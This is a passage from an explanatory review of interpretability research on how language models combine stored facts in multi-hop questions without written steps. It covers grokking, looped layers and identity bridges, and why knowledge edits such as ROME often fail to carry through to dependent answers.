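Biran et al. and Liu et al. both used Patchscopes to test Llama 3 8B on two-hop questions, and both found that, on average, the bridge appears before the answer. The average layers were 8.9 for the bridge and 13.5 for the answer in the first study, and 4.6 and 10.1 in the second. The studies differ by three to four layers, probably because they used different questions, and this difference is larger than the whole inversion on four-hop questions. The four-hop result does not contradict the two-hop averages, and neither result contradicts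 the arithmetic example, which used a much larger model and a different lens, and tested calculation rather than recall of facts.

Two studies disagree about the order of the hops in individual two-hop questions. Biran and colleagues conclude that the answer typically appears only after the model has resolved the first hop, whereas Liu and colleagues find the reverse order in 37.2% of the cases they could compare. Noise could explain some of these cases. Direct associations could explain others, because Liu and colleagues selected questions by whether the model knew the single facts, which does not rule out such shortcuts.

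The two groups also disagree about why back-patching works. Biran and colleagues think it lets the early layers look up the second fact, while Liu and colleagues think it strengthens an early signal for the answer. The repair rates fit both explanations. To distinguish them, a researcher could replace Lennon with another singer in the late vector before moving it back. If the early layers look up the spouse, the output should change to the new singer's spouse. If the vector mainly carries the answer, the output should still be "Yoko Ono".

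In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the bridge took effect earlier than swapping the answer. This supports the sequential hypothesis for two-hop questions, and the evidence does not depend on when a word becomes readable. However, the timing was measured only in trials where the swaps succeeded. That sample would tend to exclude questions the model answers by direct association, because swapping the bridge does not change their answers.

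## Why can a model know both facts and still fail to combine them?

A model trained on ordinary text may answer a two-hop question correctly because it memorised the answer, or wrongly because it stored one of the facts poorly. To rule out both explanations, researchers train models on facts about invented entities. They write every fact into the training data and decide which pairs of facts the model also sees in combination. If the model correctly answers a question about a new combination, it can't have memorised the answer. If it fails although it can state both facts, the problem must lie in combining them.

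Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, designed a version of this experiment that later studies build on. Their artificial world has 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity is the subject of 20 random facts, which makes 40,000 facts in total. Every entity and relation is a single token, so a fact is a string of three tokens, such as "Tom teacher Maria". A two-hop example has four, as in "Tom teacher birthplace Lima", and leaves out the bridge entity, Maria. (The real tokens mean nothing outside the experiment. The names here only make the example readable.)

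The model trains on all 40,000 facts. Two-hop training examples also use 38,000 of them, the chained facts. The model sees the other 2,000, the isolated facts, only on their own.

### Combining comes long after memorising

Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style model on the single facts and on 7.2 two-hop examples for every chained fact. After about 14,000 training steps, the model reproduced more than 99% of its training data, but its accuracy on new combinations of chained facts had not risen above 9.2%. After roughly 50 times as many steps, that accuracy was almost perfect, a kind of delayed generalisation that researchers call grokking. On new combinations of isolated facts, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

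The logit lens and activation patching showed what had changed inside the model. After grokking, the lower layers look up the first fact and represent "Maria" at the position of "teacher" by layer 5. The upper layers then combine Maria with "birthplace" to find Lima. When the model had only memorised its examples, Maria was already readable at that position, but replacing the vector representing Maria hardly affected the answer. Someone using only the logit lens would have wrongly concluded that the model was already making the second hop.

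Wang and colleagues explain the change by how much each method has to store. With the numbers above, memorising requires storing 40,000 single facts and 273,600 composed ones. Combining requires storing the 40,000 single facts in the lower layers and a second copy, in the upper layers, of those that serve as a second hop, which makes at most 80,000 in total. Training included weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero and so favours the method that needs less storage.

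Several results fit this explanation. With 18 two-hop examples per fact instead of 7.2, memorising becomes even less efficient by comparison, and the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting its training data. Stronger weight decay also made grokking happen sooner. Adding entities while keeping the same ratio of two-hop examples to facts made no difference.

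This also explains why a model can fail to combine two facts it knows. Training leads the upper layers to store a second copy of a fact only if that fact has served as the second hop of a training example, and isolated facts never have. The model can therefore find the right bridge entity but have nothing about it stored in the upper layers.

Results from a second task, in which the model compared two entities, such as deciding which of two people is younger, support this. After grokking, the model answered correctly even when the comparison involved isolated facts. The two lookups don't depend on each other, so the same lower layers can do both at once and the model doesn't need a second copy of the facts. Greenblatt's tests of large models showed a similar difference between recalling two numbers to add them and using the sum for a further lookup.

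### Which of the two facts causes the failure?

Both facts were isolated in the composition test that failed, so we can't tell from the result whether the first or the second was the obstacle. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, 2026) rebuilt the experiment with the same numbers of entities, relations and layers, and tested all four combinations of isolated and non-isolated facts.

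As before, the model eventually answered new questions that combined two chained facts. Later in training, it also got much better at questions that began with an isolated fact and ended with a chained one. But accuracy stayed near chance whenever the second fact was isolated, whether or not the first was. For example, the model can learn to answer "Tom teacher birthplace" if it has seen "Tom teacher Maria" only on its own but has used Maria's birthplace in other two-hop examples. It can't if Maria's birthplace is the fact it has seen only on its own.

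To understand the successes, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model represents Maria the same way whichever fact leads to her. Another such fact might be "Paul sister Maria". They ran the question about Tom's teacher, but at layer 5 they replaced the vector for the bridge with the one the model computes for Paul's sister. If the two vectors are interchangeable, the answer should still be Lima. The vector at "birthplace" might already contain the answer, so they also replaced that vector with one from a question with a different answer. Replacing the bridge vector with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model did depend on it.

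Early in training, few of these swaps preserved the answer. The model apparently represented Maria one way as Tom's teacher and another way as Paul's sister. Swaps with vectors from chained facts began to work at about the time the model learned to answer new questions made of two chained facts. Swaps with vectors from isolated facts worked later, when accuracy also rose on questions that begin with an isolated fact. This timing is what one would expect if the second lookup requires a consistent representation of Maria, though it doesn't prove that one change caused the other.

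The second hop fails because the upper layers have not learned to look up the fact it needs. On the single fact "Maria birthplace Lima", the lower layers find Lima by layer 5, so training on that fact alone only teaches the upper layers to turn this result into the output token. On the two-hop question, the same upper layers receive Maria and have to look up her birthplace.

Zhang and colleagues checked this by testing how well a single matrix could replace the upper layers:

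h_final ≈ W · h_layer

For single facts, the approximation was almost exact from layer 5 onwards, so those layers do little more than change the format. It was clearly worse for two-hop questions at layer 5, where the model still has to combine Maria with "birthplace".

The matrix test describes what the upper layers do but can't establish that this causes the failure. Another experiment gives better evidence of the cause. After normal training, the researchers trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, presented as pairs of internal vectors for the entity and the relation instead of as tokens. Although this training contained no two-hop examples, accuracy rose substantially on both kinds of question that had failed. This would be expected if the upper layers had lacked those facts in a form they could use.

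### Running the same layers twice

The extra training stage takes a lot of compute, and it has to cover every fact that might serve as a second hop. A looped model avoids both problems. Zhang and colleagues gave the bottom four and top four layers of their model the same weights, so the vectors leaving the fourth layer go through the same four layers again. A forward pass is as long as before, but the model stores its facts only once.

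On the first run, these layers look up Tom's teacher, Maria. On the second, they look up her birthplace using the same weights that store it as a single fact, so it need not have appeared as a second hop in training. Back-patching also sends late activations to early layers, but in models that were not trained to use them there.

Reusing the layers helps only if they can process their own output, so the vector for Maria from the first run has to resemble the vector the model computes for the token "Maria". Zhang and colleagues measured this resemblance with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity between the bridge vector at layer 5 and the vector for the written name at layer 1 was −0.003 in the standard model and 0.813 in the looped one.

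The table compares the results on new two-hop questions. The Llama-style model has a more modern design and trained on the same artificial facts.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard GPT-style model | Looped GPT-style model | Looped Llama-style model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chained | Chained | solved | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Chained | clear gains, late in training | 97% | 99% |
| Chained | Isolated | near chance | 97% | 83% |
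| Isolated | Isolated | near chance | 84% | 54% |

On natural-language facts from Wikidata, the looped GPT-style model scored 79% when only the second fact was isolated and 66% when both were. So looping removes most of the obstacle, but questions with two isolated facts remain the hardest. Wang and colleagues had earlier reported that sharing weights between layers improved their results on isolated facts.

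Combining familiar facts in new ways is also a different skill from following chains longer than any in the training data. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), which studies models that can repeat their layers, tests the two skills separately and calls the second depth extrapolation. Zhang and colleagues tried only one repetition and two hops, so their results concern only new combinations.

### What each further hop costs

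*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) tests how much training a model needs to answer questions with three or four hops. The researchers, a different group from the one that studied knowledge circuits, trained the smallest GPT-2 design from scratch. Their larger dataset has 500 entities in five levels of 100. Each entity has 20 relations, all leading to entities on the next level. The training data contains every individual fact and a sample of questions that all have the same number of hops. The test questions are new.

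With 100 starting entities and 20 possible relations at each hop, there are 20² · 100 = 40,000 possible two-hop questions. The model learned the task from half of them. The table shows the smallest number of training questions, among those the researchers tried, that raised accuracy above 80%.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
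| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

For two hops, 20,000 questions was the only size tried, so fewer might have been enough. For four hops, accuracy jumped from 6.3% with one million questions to 100% with two million.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the amount of training data needed grows exponentially with the number of hops. Results from three chain lengths can't establish an exponential law on their own, but a further experiment supports the reasoning behind it. When every four-hop question began with the same two relations, 20,000 training questions were enough, although each answer still required four facts. As the researchers allowed more relations in those two positions, the number of questions needed rose quickly. The amount of data needed therefore depends mainly on the number of possible sequences of relations, which multiplies by 20 with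 each hop, rather than on the number of facts to combine.

The order of training greatly changed how much data the model needed. When it learned two-hop questions first, then added three-hop and finally four-hop ones, 100,000 four-hop questions were enough instead of two million. When all three lengths were mixed from the start, it still needed two million. The researchers found that the early stages built the lookups for the first hops, and later stages added to them. Ordinary pretraining text is probably closer to the mixture, since nobody sorts it by the number of hops.

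Longer chains also use more layers. In the model that had learned four-hop questions, Yao and colleagues replaced the vector at the last token with one from a question that differed in only one entity along the chain. Changing the first bridge entity had the most effect in layer 1, changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later entities mattered in later layers. Researchers have had trouble confirming this strict order in large pretrained models. Unlike those models, this one was trained on millions of four-hop questions and no ordinary text that could have taught it direct associations.

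They also prove a lower bound on the number of layers L for k hops:

L ≥ k / (8 · p · d · H)

Here p is the number of bits the model uses to store each number, d is the length of its vectors, and H is the number of attention heads per layer. The proof relies on word order. In a question such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", the model processes the relations before the name. At the final tokens, it can therefore use only the information about the relations that the attention heads carry forward, which is a limited number of bits per layer. For some sets of relations, the number of different functions that a chain can express grows exponentially with its length, so the model needs more bits, and eventually more layers, to distinguish them.

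The bound shows that the number of layers required grows with the number of hops, but it hardly constrains chains of practical length. With vectors of 768 numbers, 12 heads and 16 bits, the bound's denominator is about 1.2 million, so even a chain of a million hops would not require a second layer. The theorem also covers only the worst-case set of relations and assumes that attention does not depend on the entity in the question. The intervention experiment is therefore better evidence that a real model uses additional layers for each hop.

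### The same entity as output and as input

Zhang and colleagues' similarity measurements suggest that the model represents the bridge entity with different vectors in the two facts. In "Tom teacher Maria", Maria is an output, so the model learns to produce a vector that makes it write her name. In "Maria birthplace Lima", she is an input, and the model starts from the vector of the written token. No single fact requires the two vectors to match. A chain of thought avoids this problem because the model writes "Maria" and then reads it.

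*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) proposes adding training examples, called identity bridges, in which the input and output are both Maria. It reports that these examples restored two-hop answers where the model had previously failed.

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, prove that such examples are necessary in a very simplified model with one attention layer and one linear layer. They train it only on single facts, here with names added:

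- Tom, teacher → Maria
- Maria, birthplace → Lima
- Maria, identity → Maria

The first and third examples have the same output. Training therefore pulls the internal vectors for Tom and Maria towards each other until they point in almost the same direction. If V is the matrix that produces these vectors and W the linear layer that reads them, then, leaving out the attention weights,

W(V·Tom + V·birthplace) ≈ W(V·Maria + V·birthplace) → Lima.

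What the model learned about Maria now also applies to Tom. Without the third example, the two vectors stay almost perpendicular and the model does no better than chance. An actual GPT-2, trained in the usual way on data of this form, answered 99.7% of the two-hop questions correctly when the data included identity bridges and none when it didn't.

The test is easier than the one in the earlier experiments, though. Its prompt contains Tom and "birthplace" but not "teacher", and Tom has only one fact of his own, so the model can succeed by treating Tom as if he were Maria. If Tom also had a sister, that would not be enough, because the model would need to follow the relation named in the question to know whose birthplace to give. Identity bridges are also necessary only for models whose training contains no two-hop examples. The model in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* combined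 chained facts without identity bridges, because its many two-hop examples taught the upper layers to use the bridge vector directly.

### Invented facts in pretrained models

All of these models were small and started with no knowledge. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans taught invented facts to models already trained on large amounts of ordinary text: Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

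The experiment used 693 invented triplets of a person, that person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. In one of them, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. For 450 triplets, the training data contained the two single facts and the two-hop question of where the person's spouse was born, answered once with written steps and once without. For the other 243, it contained only the single facts. With 30 paraphrases of each item, this came to 68,580 pairs of questions and answers. The model was then tested on the two-hop questions about those 243 triplets.

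All four models learned the single facts, and they did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, they performed at chance. Llama and Qwen gave the correct city no more probability than a city taken from the answer to another question.

A model may fail because it stores the two facts in the wrong order, with the spouse's birthplace in earlier layers than the marriage. Balesni and colleagues point out that this can't be the whole explanation. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, the order would be right about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50%. They also enforced the right order in Llama, but this did not improve accuracy. They trained only layers 0–12 on the marriages and only layers 12–24 on the birthplaces, then trained the whole model on the two-hop questions.

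Next, they tried to teach the first hop directly. During training, they rewarded the model if its layer 10 vector at the end of the words describing the spouse either predicted the spouse's name or resembled the vector for that name. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether having the right bridge entity in that layer would have been enough.

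Llama did answer some two-hop questions correctly without written steps when the two facts had always appeared in the same training document, or when the researchers put both facts in the prompt with ten other triplets. The first result is weak evidence that Llama combined the facts. As Balesni and colleagues note, the model can learn a direct association between "Russ" and "Showing" when they occur in the same document. In the second case, the model doesn't need to recall either fact, because attention can reach both in the prompt.

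The last experiment gives much better evidence. The researchers taught Llama only the first fact, for example that Scala is the favourite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, an invented person. The second fact, that Martin Odersky created Scala, came from pretraining. No text could have linked Nadia to Odersky before the experiment. Across 17 such datasets, each with about 20 invented facts, the model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps. If all the correct answers came from cases where the model knew both facts, it combined them in roughly 31% of those cases.

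### Why does a fact from pretraining help?

Balesni and colleagues suspect that models fail to combine two invented facts because of the mismatch between the bridge as output and the bridge as input. They acknowledge that this does not explain why one real fact is enough to change the result, and they leave that question open. They ruled out some simple differences between the experiments, such as the learning rate and the number of paraphrases, as the cause.

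The experiments with small models suggest that a model may fail to combine two facts when it has seen the second only in isolation. In all 17 datasets, the invented fact came first and the real one second. The model had seen the invented fact only on its own, but ordinary text can use the fact of who created Scala in many ways, including in sentences that refer to Scala without naming it. This resembles the combination of an isolated first fact and a chained second fact, which Zhang and colleagues' standard model learned to handle. In the test with two invented facts, the second fact was isolated, the condition under which Zhang and colleagues' model failed. Karmim and colleagues' results fit the same pattern, since the models could not combine facts about invented people who had appeared only in single facts.

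If this is right, the model should fail again when the fact from pretraining comes first. A researcher could test this by teaching the model that an invented festival takes place in Helsinki, then asking which festival takes place in the capital of Finland. The model would first need to recall from pretraining that the capital is Helsinki. None of the 17 datasets has this form, so we can't tell from them whether a fact from pretraining helps in either position or only when it comes second.

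The model that combined Nadia with Scala had no training on two-hop questions, so it must already have been able to make a second hop after pretraining. Llama's failure with two invented facts therefore means only that it could not apply this ability to facts it had just learned, not that it lacks the ability.

It is also less surprising that the 450 two-hop examples did not teach the models to combine new facts, given how Wang and colleagues count what a model must store. To memorise the examples, a model stores 900 single facts and 450 composed ones, or 1,350 items. To combine facts, it stores the same 900 facts and a second copy of the 450 birthplaces in its upper layers, which is also 1,350. In the artificial world with 40,000 facts, combining required far fewer stored items than memorising, but here the totals are equal. Balesni and colleagues mention the low ratio of two-hop examples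 to single facts as a possible weakness of their design.

Facts from pretraining may also be stored in more places. Hochman and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B could recall most facts by a second, deeper route. A model that stores facts about Scala in several layers is more likely to be able to use them after a late first hop. But location alone is unlikely to explain the failure, because storing the invented birthplaces in later layers did not help. During that training, the model always started from the written name "Hay", so the upper layers learned to respond to a vector that came from the token. They were not trained on the vector that results from looking up Russ's spouse.

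### Two hops with nothing to recall

A model can also fail to combine two facts when both are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens of web text. Some are Transformers, and others replace attention with a fixed-size running memory. The study mainly evaluates Canon layers, a small addition that mixes each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it.

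One test gives the birth years of three people. For each of three other people, it gives only the name of someone in the first group who was born in the same year. The model must then give the birth year of someone in the second group. For example, the prompt might include the facts that Ada was born in 1962 and that Carl was born in the same year as Ada, followed by a question about Carl's birth year. The prompt has about 100 tokens, and guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

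Nearly all the models stayed within five points of that level. Only the Transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50%. If a model follows the link for some questions and guesses on the rest, a score of 50% means it follows the link for a quarter of all questions. Most of the larger Transformers' advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. Adding Canon layers did not solve the problem. Yet when a prompt without unrelated text stated the requested year directly, every model trained on one trillion tokens found it at least 99.1% of the time.

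The names are random, so the weights contain nothing about Ada or Carl. The model only has to use one statement in the prompt to find another, without looking up either fact in its weights, so missing copies of the facts in the upper layers can't explain these errors. This shows that storage is not the only obstacle to two-hop answers, but models may fail for a different reason when they have to recall the facts.

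The failure is also not a fixed limit of models with 8 billion parameters. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had more training, answered some of Balesni and colleagues' questions with the facts in the prompt, and Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 could follow chains of three facts in tables without error. Allen-Zhu tested models straight after pretraining, before any training on instructions or reasoning. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple multi-hop examples from early in pretraining, so that a model learns to use facts while it is still acquiring them. The 64 runs did not test this, since they did not vary when such examples appeared. Yao and colleagues' results with small models offer some indirect support, because those models needed far fewer examples of long chains after training on short ones.

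## Does changing a stored fact change the answers that depend on it?

Replacing a model's representation of "spider" with that of "ant" during one forward pass tests whether the model uses its intermediate answer. Knowledge editing tests whether the model uses a stored fact, by overwriting that fact in the weights. If a model answers "8" when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has because it has stored that spiders have eight legs, then overwriting this fact should change that answer and every other answer that depends on it.

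Suppose a researcher edits a model so that spiders have six legs. These prompts would show how far the change reaches:

| Prompt | Role | Before | After a complete edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of legs on a spider is | edited fact | 8 | 6 |
| How many legs does a spider have? | paraphrase | 8 | 6 |
| The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is | edited fact comes second | 8 | 6 |
| The element whose atomic number is the number of legs on a spider is | edited fact comes first | oxygen | carbon |
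| The number of legs on a scorpion is | control | 8 | 8 |

In the prompt about webs, the model has to identify the spider before it can use the edited fact. The prompt about the element names the spider, but the model has to use the new number for a further lookup. The scorpion prompt tests whether the model now gives every animal six legs, because a model that did would pass the first three tests.

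### How ROME rewrites one fact

To give spiders six legs, ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, makes one MLP layer's key for "spider", k\*, produce a value v\* that leads to the answer "6". It replaces the layer's second matrix W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C summarises how keys vary and overlap in a sample of Wikipedia text. The added term is a single column multiplied by a single row, which is why the edit is called rank-one. For any key k that reaches the layer, the output changes by

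(v\* − Wk\*) · (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

When k equals k\*, the fraction is 1 and the whole change applies. If C is the identity matrix and all keys have the same length, the fraction is the cosine similarity between k and k\*, so a key with a similarity of 0.8 gets 80% of the change and a perpendicular key gets none.

An edit therefore affects only prompts that produce a similar key at the edited layer. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the subject's keys in an edit prompt and a rephrased version of it in GPT-J. The similarity fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. The problem is worse for the prompt about webs, because the word "spider" never appears. The edit can take effect only if the model already represents a spider by the edited layer, in roughly the form that the written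 word would produce.

Swapping a spider's activations for an ant's affects only one run, in which the model should treat the animal as an ant in every respect. An edit to the weights affects all later prompts, and the model should still treat the spider as a spider. To preserve the subject's identity in this way, Meng and colleagues penalise changes in how the model continues a phrase of the form "[subject] is a" when they search for v\*.

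### Edits that stop at the direct question

Two benchmarks from 2023 showed that editing a fact in a model often doesn't change the answers that depend on it. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses chains of two to four Wikidata facts that GPT-J could recall one by one. In 9,218 cases, it makes up to four false changes to the facts, and another 1,868 cases use real changes between April 2021 and April 2023. In one case, James Watt replaces Andrew Stanton as the creator of the film *WALL-E*, and the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, moves its headquarters to Beijing. The headquarters of the creator's employer should then change from Emeryville, where Pixar is, to Beijing.

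Before editing, GPT-J correctly answered 40.5% of the original multi-hop questions. After editing with ROME, it recalled 88.3% of the edited facts but correctly answered only 7.4% of the multi-hop questions. Forgotten single facts explain few of these failures, because the edited model still recalled every fact in the chain in 84.6% of cases. Even if all its correct answers came from those cases, it combined the facts correctly in less than 9% of them. After editing with MEMIT, an extension of ROME that spreads edits over several layers, the model recalled more edited facts (96.2%) but did no better on the multi-hop questions (7.0%).

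Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, asked more broadly which other facts an edit should change. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has about 5,000 edits and six kinds of test. If the edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe, then:

- Prince should also become Nicholas's brother (logical generalisation).
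- The professions of Prince's siblings should include Nicholas's (compositionality I, where the edited fact comes first).
- The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records should include Nicholas (compositionality II, where it comes second).
- The edit should also apply to "Prince Roger Nelson" (subject aliasing).
- Tyka Nelson should remain Prince's sister (preservation).
- His mother should stay the same (relation specificity).

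Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models and found poor results on most of these tests. Larger models did better. Stating the new fact in the prompt beat all the methods that changed weights, though a model that reads the fact in its prompt no longer has to recall it. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), models do worst on the two kinds of compositionality.

RippleEdits scores count only edits that pass an initial check, which asks the model directly about the edited fact. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, between 18 and 99 of 100 edits passed, depending on the conditions. A method that installs only the 18 easiest facts could therefore outscore one that installs 99.

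Newer models have the same problem. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) used a corrected version of MQuAKE. After editing with ROME, Llama 3 8B Instruct answered 86.4% of single-hop questions but only 15.5% of multi-hop ones, and Qwen2.5-7B Instruct answered 73.4% and 8.8%. Before editing, the models had answered 28.6% and 39.5% of the original multi-hop questions, respectively. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports 61.5% on single-hop questions and 12.5% on multi-hop ones for ROME on GPT-2 XL, and calls the results "orphaned facts". Its own method, which edits a circuit instead of a single layer, narrows the gap to about 25 points.

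Yao and colleagues raised the multi-hop figures to 57.1% and 63.1% by training on practice questions about each new fact. In one question about a person who has become a citizen of Japan, the model is told that a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, then asked which page mentions the person's country. Both figures are well above the unedited models' scores on their original facts, so the practice may partly teach the models to answer such questions in general.

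Some of the newer scores also come from easier tests. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a 9.4% relative improvement over the best earlier method on MQuAKE, but counts an edit as successful whenever the new answer is more probable than the old one. An edit that lowers the old answer's probability from 60% to 1% and raises the new one's from 0.1% to 2% would pass, although the model will almost certainly say something else.

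### Does the edited fact come first or second?

Accuracy on two-hop questions after an edit differs greatly with the position of the edited fact, and an average over all multi-hop questions hides this difference. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, measured accuracy separately for each position in GPT-J, using PMET, a relative of ROME that also edits early MLP layers. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, did the same with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, comparing ordinary fine-tuning with AlphaEdit, another relative of ROME. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

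| Editing method | Edited fact first | Edited fact second |
|---|---|---|
| PMET | 64 | 3 |
| AlphaEdit | 46–53 | 2–12 |
| Fine-tuning | 30 | 81–89 |

For PMET, the unedited model scored 51% and 42% on the original questions. PMET therefore did not lower accuracy when the edited fact came first, but nearly every answer was wrong when the edited fact came second.

ROME's formula suggests why the early-layer methods behave this way. They tie the new fact to the vector that the subject's written name produces. The prompt "The element whose atomic number is the number of legs on a spider is" contains the name, so the edit takes effect. The prompt about webs may never trigger the edit because the name is missing.

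Fine-tuning has the opposite pattern, probably because it trains the model to output particular words. When the edited fact comes second, the answer to the two-hop question is the word the model was just trained to output, so a high score doesn't show that the model identified the spider. Shi also checked facts about other subjects with the same relation, and the fine-tuned models answered only 26–42% of those they had answered correctly before. A model that now outputs "six" for most animals would get the question about webs right for the wrong reason, so the score needs to be read together with the scorpion test.

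He and colleagues used ROME to install single facts at different layers of GPT-J, then tested the model on rephrased direct questions and two-hop questions. The figures are again percentages of correct answers.

| Edited layer | Edited fact first: direct | Edited fact first: two-hop | Edited fact second: direct | Edited fact second: two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
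| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |

Edits to early layers work better for first-hop facts and edits to late layers for second-hop facts, as expected if the model looks up the facts in that order. For second-hop edits, two-hop accuracy rises from 3.9% at layer 5 to 10.0% at layer 20, even though the late edits often fail on the direct question itself. As a share of accuracy on the direct question, it rises from about 5% to 36%.

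Installing the same fact in six layers at once raised accuracy to 39.8% when the fact was the second step in the reasoning, but lowered it slightly, to 23.3%, when it was the first. On a separate set of test facts, the share of neighbouring facts for which the model still preferred the original answer fell from 76.3% to 17.0%. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model giving the new answer too readily.

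### Is the old fact still stored in deeper layers?

Zhang and colleagues propose that a model stores a fact in early layers for prompts that name its subject and in deeper layers for prompts that only describe the subject. If so, an edit to the early layers would leave the old answer in place when the second hop uses that fact. On MQuAKE questions where the edited facts come last in the chain, GPT-J gave the old answer almost as often after editing with PMET (41.9%) as before (44.3%).

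To find the deeper lookup, they reduced the bridge entity's logit-lens score at the final position of two-hop prompts and measured how the answer's probability changed. The change was largest at layers 17–19. Doing the same with an unrelated token had no significant effect. They also altered the outputs of individual MLP layers and found the strongest effects at layers 17–21. But they read the answer's probability directly from the altered MLP output, with no further computation in between, so this second test is weak evidence that those layers use the bridge to look up the answer.

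Their editing results are more convincing. Their method, IFMET, first edits the early layers in the usual way, then edits deeper ones with a two-hop prompt such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". This raised accuracy on the questions ending in edited facts from 6.5% to 33.4%. In a test on a smaller set of multi-hop questions, they left out one ingredient at a time:

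| Version | Multi-hop accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| PMET alone | 15.9 |
| PMET, then two-hop prompt in early layers | 15.1 |
| PMET, then direct prompt in deeper layers | 17.7 |
| PMET, then two-hop prompt in deeper layers (IFMET) | 28.4 |

Neither the depth nor the two-hop prompt was enough by itself. This fits the idea that the deeper layers respond to an internally computed representation of Spain that differs from the one the written name produces.

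IFMET may be storing the tested combinations, since Zhang and colleagues built their two-hop prompts from facts in MQuAKE. *K-Edit* (2025), which also adds two-hop edits, controls for this by removing the link under test from the additional edits. On questions with only one edited fact, accuracy changed by just 2.8%, so most of the benefit in that method did not come from memorisation.

### Was the combined answer memorised?

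A direct association between webs and eight legs would also preserve the old answer, even if the edit changed every copy of the fact about spiders. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (2024) attributes about 20% of failed multi-hop edits to such shortcuts. Erasing the shortcuts by changing individual neurons made these failures less common.

After an edit, a model may still give the old answer because it memorised the combination or because it has a deeper copy of the old fact. If memorisation is responsible, edits should fail mainly on combinations that often occur together in training text and work on unlikely ones, such as Tesla's age at death and an atomic number. If a deeper copy is responsible, edits would fail on both kinds.

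### Did the edit teach only a word to say?

When a fine-tuned fact is the first step in a two-hop question, the model usually needs a usable representation of the new bridge entity rather than a deeper copy of the fact. Shi tested this with 213 questions like "Who is the head of state of the country she is a citizen of?", asked after an edit had made the person a citizen of Japan. The fine-tuned models recalled the new facts 97–100% of the time but answered only 30% of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with 51–54% when they had their original facts.

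Shi looked at the vector where the description of the country ends. At layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, this vector was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23% of questions before the edit and in only 38% afterwards. The model had learned to answer "Japan", but in most cases the vector passed to later layers was still closer to the old country. In 25–56% of their errors, fine-tuned models, including those trained with CaKE's exercises, named the new country instead of its head of state.

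Shi tested whether this was the cause by replacing the vector with the one that the unedited model computes for "Japan" in "This is about Japan". Accuracy rose from 21–28% to 54–55% in Qwen2.5 and to 35–51% in the other two models. With the vector for the old country or an unrelated one, accuracy was at most 20%. The second lookup therefore still worked, but the edit had not supplied its input.

Shi's own editing method, LEGIBLE, trains the model to produce this input itself. If h is the vector at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and e is the unedited model's vector for "Japan", fine-tuning also minimises

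‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Another term keeps the corresponding vectors for other people unchanged. After this training, the models answered 62–71% of the questions, more than they answered with their original facts. The training phrases resemble the test questions, which could make the test easier, but LEGIBLE did equally well on the 75% of questions whose description of the bridge it had not trained on. In Balesni and colleagues' test set, models learn invented facts about people and combine them with real ones. LEGIBLE raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on this set from 17% to 49%. The same model reached 67% when the question named the real entity.

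These results also make CaKE's success look more limited. On the 213 questions, training on its exercises did about as well as plain fine-tuning (27–34%), and Shi found that CaKE's gains all came from questions whose answers already appeared in the training text.

### What can a failed edit refute?

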